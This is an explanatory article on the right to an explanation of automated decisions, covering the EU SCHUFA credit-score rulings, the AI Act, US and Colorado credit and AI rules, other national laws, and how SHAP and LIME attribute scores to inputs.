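If the controller believes that an explanation would disclose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of the information, part of it or, for some items, nothing.

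This also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that controllers could give false explanations without ever being found out. A judge or regulator who has seen the formula can compare it with what the bureau told the customer. But the bureau has to hand over the protected material only when it claims secrecy. If it sends a plausible but false explanation without mentioning secrets, someone has to suspect the explanation before anyone will check it. Supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, but they would have to decide to do so. CK became suspicious because the bureau's account so plainly contradicted the refusal, and subtler inaccuracies would be much harder to notice.

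### SCHUFA's four appeals

German courts were meanwhile working out what SCHUFA had to tell people. In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weights behind the 85.96% score of a consumer who had been refused a loan, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four other cases on 21 October 2026. Their facts differ a little but the reasoning is almost identical, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

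In the leading case, a man had received a letter from SCHUFA dated 4 October 2023. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account of the judgment, describes the letter. A table listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him in the previous twelve months, with a rating for each type of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. In scores sent to the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

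The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weights of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative value. It did not order SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the judgment that had gone against SCHUFA because it found both parts of the order too vague. It sent the case back to Dresden, together with the three other cases, and the claimants can now reword their requests.

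The Federal Court of Justice also ruled in SCHUFA's favour on when the right to an explanation applies. A person has this right only if another business relied mainly on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had affected the claimant. This requirement may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for people's own information and never sends to anyone else. The Dresden court has to establish whether SCHUFA's claim is true.

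The judgment does, however, make it considerably easier for consumers to prove their case. The claimant has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business, or a company connected with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges reasoned that a right under EU law has to be usable in practice, and that none of the three parties holds all the information. They rejected the stricter approach of six higher regional courts. They were also not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, because the duty does not show how much weight a bank actually gives the score.

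If the presumption holds, a letter like the one from 2023 is not enough. According to Pfitzer, SCHUFA would have to explain how it rates each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It would also have to explain obvious puzzles, such as very different scores for the same bank. Such an explanation would be more specific than the counterfactual one that the Court of Justice suggested. A list of ratings from "++" to "–" shows how a person did on each type of data, but not what the bureau counts as good or how much each type matters.

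SCHUFA had argued that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo reports that the judges rejected this as a general defence, though they did not rule out secrecy for particular details. It may be hard to decide which details can stay secret. For a simple score like the invented lender's, the weights are practically the formula. Disclosing the rough importance of each type of data could reveal much less about a complicated model.

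The Federal Court of Justice ruled that a person cannot use the GDPR right to demand evidence that a scoring model is scientifically sound. An applicant can find out that a missed payment lowered the score, but cannot require the bureau to prove that missed payments predict default.

Hubrig welcomes the new presumption but thinks the judges have turned a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards, because nobody can look into the scoring system until they have been refused a loan or a flat. The GDPR's structure gives this objection some support, since Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide information about the logic around the time they obtain the data. But those articles refer to the same Article 22 decisions as Article 15 does, so they do not clearly help someone whose score no business has relied on. People can still see and correct their data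 before applying for anything, but they have no right to find out in advance how SCHUFA would weigh those data.

The letters in these cases describe a scoring model that SCHUFA began replacing in spring 2026 with one based on twelve criteria. A new German provision on scoring also took effect on 20 November 2026. Hubrig argues that the judgments will still be relevant after the old model is replaced, because they interpret the GDPR and so apply to other scoring systems.

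### Rights for borrowers and people assessed by high-risk systems

The GDPR right has a large gap. If a loan officer properly considers an application and makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply to the lender, however much the officer learned from a model. *SCHUFA Holding* closes part of the gap by treating a decisive score as a decision in itself, but Article 22 still does not cover a score that merely helped the officer decide.

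Under Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit, a consumer can ask for an explanation whenever the check on their ability to repay involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The directive works through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply a year later. Germany missed the adoption deadline, and a Bundestag committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

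Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including recruitment, education, public benefits and credit scoring. Article 26(11) requires deployers to give notice, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation.

| | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 26(11) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The lender | The deployer | The deployer |
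| Trigger | A check on a consumer's ability to repay uses automated processing of personal data | An Annex III system makes decisions about people or helps to make them | A decision based on an Annex III system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Degree of automation | Partial automation is enough | Partial automation is enough | Partial automation is enough |
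| Content | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision; the consumer can also respond and ask for a review | Notice that the person is subject to the use of the system | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Exceptions | None in the paragraph itself, but the directive generally excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000 | Law enforcement follows separate rules on information | Critical infrastructure; restrictions under EU or national law; cases where other EU law already gives the right |
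| Start date | 20 November 2026, through national law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading of the Act |

The directive would give the hypothetical applicant the simplest route to an explanation. Because the lender used an automated score, it must provide one, and the applicant does not have to show that the score was decisive. But the lender may know little about a score it bought, so it will need information from the bureau to give a proper explanation. The lender would be wise to secure access to that information in their contract before any customer asks.

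Article 86 is most useful outside credit. Suppose a recruiter sees a system's ranking of sixty candidates, reads some of the applications and rejects a candidate placed fortieth. If the recruiter exercised real judgment, the GDPR right does not apply. Article 86 would still require the employer to explain what part the ranking played and which elements of the decision mattered most. Describing the software alone would not be enough, because the recruiter's reasons are also part of the decision.

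The wording requires less explanation of the system itself than the GDPR right does. It covers only the system's "role", whereas the Court of Justice reads the GDPR as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles behind a result. An employer might claim to comply by saying that it used a ranking to choose whom to interview, without saying what lowered the candidate's place. Whether courts will accept this depends on how they interpret "clear and meaningful". They may well draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since both provisions concern understanding a decision that has already affected someone.

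The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only some of the AI systems that affect patients. A diagnostic model that counts as a medical device is normally classed as high-risk under product-safety law rather than Annex III, so the right does not apply to it. The right would apply to a system that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for healthcare, because Annex III lists that use.

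### Has the AI Act's right to explanation started?

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies needed for supervision and compliance checks. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

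The new timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The delay covers the notice duty in Article 26(11), which is in Section 3, as well as the provider's duty to supply instructions for use and the deployer's duties to monitor the system and keep its logs.

The general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to Article 86 because the article is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions. Lawmakers rewrote the list of exceptions only weeks before that date and could have added Article 86, but did not. On this reading, a rejected job applicant can already ask for an explanation.

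But the right applies only if the decision involves "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Article 6, which is in the postponed Section 1. An operator could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right cannot apply before then. The applicant might answer that Annex III itself is not postponed and that anyone can check whether it lists recruitment. However, the list alone does not show which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do not pose a significant risk.

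The literal reading seems slightly stronger, since it follows the dates that lawmakers chose. But the result is awkward, because people would have a right to an explanation of a system's role more than a year before anyone had a duty to tell them the system is being used. An operator that already owes explanations under the GDPR or the credit directive would lose little by also preparing to answer requests under Article 86.

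The notice duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, but they fill little of this gap because they mainly aim to make AI recognisable. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must generally be told. A bank whose customers apply through a chatbot must therefore make sure they know it is a machine, but Article 50 does not require the bank to mention a model that scores the application in the background.

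### The proposed change to Article 22

The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing more automated decisions for contracts. Currently, a fully automated decision has to be "necessary" for the contract, and a lender that could reasonably have a person decide may struggle to show that automation meets this test. Under the draft described by PPC Land, the fact that a person could make the decision would no longer count against automating it.

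The regulation that the Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026 did not include this change. It amended the AI Act and two other laws, on aviation safety and machinery, but not the GDPR. The German judges were still applying the existing Article 22 in October.

If the change becomes law, more lenders could lawfully automate their decisions. This would not in itself weaken the right to an explanation, because the Federal Court of Justice held that the right does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. A bureau would still owe the same explanation of a decisive score, provided that lawmakers kept the link between Articles 15 and 22. However, the applicant could no longer argue that the lender should not have left the decision to a machine.

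## What do other countries require?

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. Its strongest duty to explain covers refusals of credit, while state laws and court rulings cover some decisions about jobs, benefits and prison sentences. Colorado and California will apply broader rules from 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom has loosened the rule it inherited from the GDPR, and several other countries have adopted rights similar to the GDPR's.

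### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and a federal rule called Regulation B defines what counts as one. The lender can put its reasons in the refusal letter or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It must give the principal reasons. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score, so the invented lender could not give "you scored 320 and we require 350" as its reason.

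The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant might not see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

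Lenders can choose the principal reasons in more than one way. The commentary describes two methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the invented lender has these figures:

| Factor | This applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
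|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +120 | +115 | +140 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −10 | −50 |
| Debt | −60 | −50 | −40 |

The first method gives the missed payment as the main reason, because the applicant scores 30 points below average on it, and debt as the second. Under the second method, the applicant scores 10 points above average on missed payments, so the letter would mention only income and debt. The commentary accepts either method, but only the first would alert the applicant to the false record.

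The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, which the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Neither act requires the lender to reconsider the loan once the bureau has corrected the file, although the applicant can apply again.

### Can a lender plead that its model is too complex?

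In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*). Lenders could not use their failure to understand their own model as a defence. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, pointed out at the time that buying the model from someone else was no excuse either.

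A second circular (CFPB, 2023) covered the checklist of reasons on the regulator's sample forms. Lenders could not tick the closest reason if it did not accurately describe why they had made the decision. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to identify the spending behaviour, since "purchasing history" would be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores used in hiring. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025), the CFPB considers guidance generally non-binding and says it creates no substantive rights.

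If that is right, the withdrawal took no rights away. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complex models. An applicant can still sue a lender that breaks the rules and recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But the regulator has said it will reduce enforcement to what the law strictly requires, so lenders with opaque models have less reason to fear an investigation.

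### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

Colorado's law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The 2024 law required the system to be a "substantial factor", which was probably a stricter test, according to a law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado's current law would probably still cover the recruiter with sixty ranked applications, whose decision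 may fall outside the GDPR's right.

The exact boundary was still in dispute in late 2026. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that Colorado asked the public which of two tests it should use, and that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. A revised draft in October included a presumption of material influence. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to match the statute.

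An operator has duties at three points:

- Before the decision, it must give notice that it uses such a system. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
- Within 30 days after a decision that goes against someone, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out the system's name, version and provider, and the types and sources of personal data used.
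- If the person asks, it must tell them how to correct inaccurate data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the available primary evidence rather than accept the system's output by default. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The invented applicant could therefore have the missed payment removed but could not demand that the lender correct the score of 320. They would have to ask for a review, in which the lender could rescore them at 360.

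### Where did the reasons go?

The 2024 law required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new statute requires only a description of the decision and the system's role, so an operator could argue that "our system scored your application and we refused it" is enough. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would close this gap by requiring specific principal reasons and, like Regulation B, rejecting a bare reference to internal standards.

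The August draft also goes further than Regulation B. If a score was a principal reason for a decision, the operator must disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. For example, a landlord might double a tenant's deposit because a system scored the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the 82 and say that it was based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. If the tenant asked, the landlord would also have to name every source of the data, including any intermediary data broker.

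These details would help the invented applicant find out which bureau had supplied the false record. However, the draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific reasons, and these would not reveal the error without the information about sources. Under the draft, an operator also breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision. The CFPB took a similar position in 2022 but has since withdrawn it.

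Under the draft, a lender could send one letter instead of two if the federal credit notice also includes the information Colorado requires about the system and the applicant's rights, and arrives within 30 days of the decision.

Business groups asked for changes at the October hearing because they feared conflicts with existing laws and thought the timetable was too tight, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt the final version by 1 January 2027.

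### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's new law drops the duty to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Operators no longer have to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments or report to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). EPIC considers these requirements important protections.

Goodwin expects companies to keep doing much of this work anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between provider and operator according to fault and voids contract terms that would shift that liability. A company that has tested its system can more easily show that it took care. But this incentive depends on somebody bringing a discrimination claim, and a person who receives a single refusal letter will seldom have the evidence to suspect a pattern. Impact assessments would have required operators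 to look for such patterns before anybody complained.

The exemptions also changed. Goodwin notes that banks lost theirs, which matters a great deal for lending. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and others covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt, though they must tell patients in general terms that they use such technology, and give more information if a system helps decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration are also exempt, so the law offers patients much less than its list of subjects suggests. The law also excludes fraud prevention, so a bank customer might not get an explanation if a fraud model flags their account.

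Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The penalty can reach $20,000 per violation (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act, if a fix is possible and they did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. An applicant whose lender sends a vague letter by mistake may therefore have no practical remedy under this law, although federal law still allows a lawsuit over a credit refusal.

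A court case could delay even this modest enforcement. In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection, and the federal government moved to join the case. The state agreed to hold off enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the resulting court order, which also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. If it still applies in January, operators will be legally required to comply, but the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, will be unable to act.

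The new law removed many of the provisions that xAI challenged, so some or all of its claims may no longer matter. The case was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

### California's higher threshold

California's privacy regulator issued its own rules on automated decisions. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties described here. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

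California's rules apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules would probably not cover the recruiter with sixty ranked applications, as long as the recruiter genuinely reviewed them.

Where the rules apply, they give people a right to opt out before the decision, which Colorado's new law does not. A business can avoid offering the opt-out in some cases, for instance by letting people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. People can also ask how the system's logic worked and how the business used the output in their case.

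Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt. For example, California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. Federal credit rules are therefore likely to remain more useful than California's rules to a refused borrower there who wants to know the reasons.

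### Secret scores in American courts

Public bodies must also follow the Constitution, which forbids them from taking away people's liberty or property without due process. Two cases show how much that protection helps someone who wants to examine a secret score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district used a private company's model to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company kept its method secret even from the district, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district was also reluctant to correct mistakes, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everybody else's.

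A federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right, and allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The judge did not order the company to reveal its trade secrets. If a secret method could not satisfy due process, the remedy was to stop the district from using it for such decisions. Because the parties settled before trial, the ruling is a strong statement of principle but not a final judgment. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

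*State v. Loomis* (2016) reached the opposite result. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car used in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, that rated him as high risk. The company behind COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighed the factors.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the decision. Courts could still consider such scores but could not treat them as decisive. Reports containing the scores also had to include warnings, among them that the method was secret and that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minority offenders.

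The Wisconsin court's reasoning works best when the problem is a false input, such as someone else's missed payment. A defendant who can see only the inputs cannot tell whether the model gives too much weight to a correct one. The warnings call for caution but do not help judges work out how wrong a particular score is. The cases differ largely because the scores played different roles. Houston could end a teacher's job because of a score, while the Wisconsin judge had other reasons for the sentence. As with the German credit scores, someone has to establish how much a score mattered.

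Neither ruling would help the invented loan applicant, because due process generally restricts the government and not private lenders.

### The United Kingdom loosens its rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation that fully automates a significant decision no longer has to rely on one of the GDPR's three exceptions. It can generally use any of the normal legal grounds for processing personal data except the new one for officially recognised interests, such as preventing crime. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

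Article 22A covers decisions made without "meaningful human involvement" and requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers use regulations to change what counts as meaningful involvement, without a new act of Parliament.

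People in the UK still have the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts may consider the EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet but do not have to follow it. A British lender must provide some information, but how much detail it must give about a particular score is less certain than in the EU.

### Must an official ask how the AI works?

Articles 22A to 22D do not cover an official who makes a real decision with the help of AI. Older public law may fill part of this gap. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords considered whether a minister had a proper basis for overruling a local council on school selection. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

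The argument for applying this duty to AI starts from the fact that a recommendation is useful only if the official knows what it means. Suppose a caseworker stops a benefit because a system labels the claim high risk. The label could refer to fraud, a missing document, or only a resemblance to claims the agency has investigated. A caseworker who does not know which does not know enough to decide whether the claimant is entitled to the money. They may also need to know how often the system is wrong about people in similar circumstances, and whether it was given all the evidence.

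The main difficulty is that judges give public bodies wide discretion over how much to investigate, and intervene only if the choice was unreasonable. A department could reply that it tested the system thoroughly and that caseworkers can reasonably rely on the results. That reply seems adequate for a routine case with no warning signs, but it is much weaker if the claimant has produced a document that contradicts the system, or if nobody in the department knows how the supplier tested it.

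A 2020 case about police facial recognition, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, supports part of the argument, although it concerned a different duty. The Court of Appeal held that the police had not done enough to find out whether their software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse them, because the duty to consider equality was their own. Courts could reason in the same way about the duty to inquire. Even then, an official would have to inquire but not necessarily explain anything to the claimant, who might learn what the official had asked only by going to court.

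### Five other countries

Most of the laws in the table below cover personal data in general. Canada's federal directive and South Korea's AI Basic Act deal specifically with automated systems.

| Country and law | Who has duties | What they owe | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments that use systems to make administrative decisions or assist with them | An impact assessment, notice, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision | April 2020 for new systems |
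| Canada: Quebec's private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Businesses that make fully automated decisions | Notice; on request, the data used and the main reasons and factors; a chance to put one's case to a person who can review the decision | September 2023 |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Organisations that make fully automated decisions, except for certain official acts | An explanation or review on request; in serious cases, a qualified right to refuse the decision | March 2024 |
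| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Articles 31 and 34 | Businesses that provide high-impact AI | Advance notice, human oversight and, as far as technically possible, a plan for explaining results and their main criteria | January 2026 |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Organisations that use personal data for automated decisions | Transparency and fair results; for decisions with a major effect, an explanation and a right to refuse a solely automated decision | November 2021 |
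| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Organisations that make solely automated decisions affecting people's interests | Review on request and clear information about criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | September 2020 |
| Australia: Privacy Act, Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 | Organisations under the act whose software makes significant decisions or contributes substantially and directly to them | A description in the privacy policy of the kinds of decisions and personal data involved | 10 December 2026 |

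Quebec's law fits the invented loan case well. The lender would have to disclose the data it used and the main factors in its decision, and tell the applicant about the right to correct the data. These duties would not apply if a person took a real part in the decision. Canada's federal directive, like Colorado's law, covers partly automated decisions, but the directive applies only within the federal government.

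South Korea also has a separate rule for credit, in force since 2020. People can ask a lender or credit bureau to explain an automated assessment. They can also submit information in their favour and request a correction and a new calculation. The right to request a new calculation addresses a gap in US federal law, which does not require a lender to reconsider after a credit report is corrected.

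Brazil's right to a review does not guarantee that a person will carry it out. A 2018 presidential measure dropped that requirement, and in 2019 the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. An organisation could therefore try to comply by running the case through a machine again. If a company refuses to disclose its criteria because of trade secrecy, though, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, which could uncover a problem that an individual explanation would miss.

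Australia's new duty requires only a system-level explanation. A refused applicant could read in the lender's policy that its software uses payment histories, but not whether a missed payment had affected their own application. They would have to ask for their data under a separate right of access.

### A treaty on contesting AI decisions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has tried to set a common minimum. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The EU, the UK and the United States had all signed by then, but signing alone does not bind them to the convention's duties.

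Article 14 of the convention covers AI systems that can significantly affect human rights. It requires states to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest decisions that such a system made or "substantially informed". This wording includes decisions by people who relied on AI, so it reaches further than Article 22A in the UK or section 12.1 in Quebec. But states can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take other suitable measures. A loan applicant could not rely on the convention alone to demand an explanation from a bank.

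The convention and most of the national laws focus on serious decisions, and many also protect trade secrets. They differ most on what happens when a person makes the final decision. An employer whose recruiters use the same ranking tool in the same way in several countries may owe an explanation in Colorado but not in California or Quebec. The employer cannot always predict whether a court will consider a recruiter's involvement meaningful, but it could avoid much of this uncertainty by recording the reasons for every rejection.

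## Can technical methods give the true reasons for a score?

European and American law both require the reasons a system actually used. The invented lender can read these from its formula, but a lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees has to infer them from the model's behaviour. Its explanation should be faithful, which means it should report what really produced the score. The two main approaches are feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations, like the one the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case.

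### Dividing a shortfall among the inputs

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

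Imagine learning about an applicant one fact at a time. At first, the best guess at the score is the average. Each fact shifts the guess, and after the last fact the guess equals the actual score. The size of a shift can depend on which facts came earlier, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

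Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a set of facts already known, and $v(S)$ is the expected score given those facts. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$.

The invented lender's formula only adds and subtracts, so if the inputs are independent of one another, the order makes no difference. Each contribution is the weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose this time that the average applicant scores 370:

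| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €3,200 | 4 × (30 − 32) = −8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −40 × (1 − 0.2) = −32 |
| Debt as a share of income | 30% | 25% | −2 × (30 − 25) = −10 |
| Score | 320 | 370 | −50 |

The contributions add up to the 50-point shortfall. A letter based on them would list the missed payment first, and the applicant would see the false record.

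The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender took another 30 points off anyone with both a missed payment and debts of at least 30% of income, and compared the applicant with someone who had neither. The extra 30 points are attributed to the debt if the missed payment comes first, and to the missed payment if the debt comes first. The Shapley value attributes 15 of these points to each, which is a reasonable convention, although the penalty comes from the combination.

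Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive way of dividing a score among its inputs that meets three conditions. The contributions and the average score must add up to the actual score, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes to give it more effect. The 2022 proposal *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* adapted the same approach to American refusal letters. But the proof leaves open which applicants the lender should use for the comparison, so it does not establish a uniquely correct explanation.

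### Compared with whom?

Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with approved applicants who also have one missed payment. On average, these applicants earn €3,600, have debts of 20% and score 364. Income now contributes −24 points, debt −20 and the missed payment nothing. The contributions again add up to the correct total, −44, but the letter would list income and debt and leave out the false record.

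*Do not explain without context* (2021) showed the same effect on credit data by comparing one applicant with all applicants, with those who repaid and with those who defaulted. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) called the usual choice of comparison group "arbitrary" and proposed comparing people with altered versions of themselves that would have received the other decision.

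In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026), Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of comparison group matters. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. One version used 50 chosen at random, and the other used the 50 most similar to the applicant.

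Changing the comparison group changed the main reason for 32% of the refusals. Keeping the comparison group but replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the main reason much more than the model's errors did.

Sudjianto and Burakov selected an extreme case in which a refused applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. Two correct calculations gave different main reasons for the refusal. Compared with the random group, the late payments accounted for more than the whole shortfall. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, so compared with that group, the main reason was heavy use of credit.

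The records were simulated, so real lenders might see a different rate. But real lenders can choose the comparison group, because the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one. A lender could at least name the group in its letter, for example "compared with applicants we narrowly approved".

### A straight line near one applicant

Another popular method, LIME, imitates the model's behaviour around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that would work like this for a loan:

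1. Describe the applicant by a few simple features, such as "has a missed payment".
2. Create thousands of artificial variants by switching some of the features off at random.
3. Run the real model on every variant.
4. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the applicant.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted results, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula $g$ that minimises

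$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the real model, $z'$ is the simplified description of variant $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is the variant's weight, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises long formulas.

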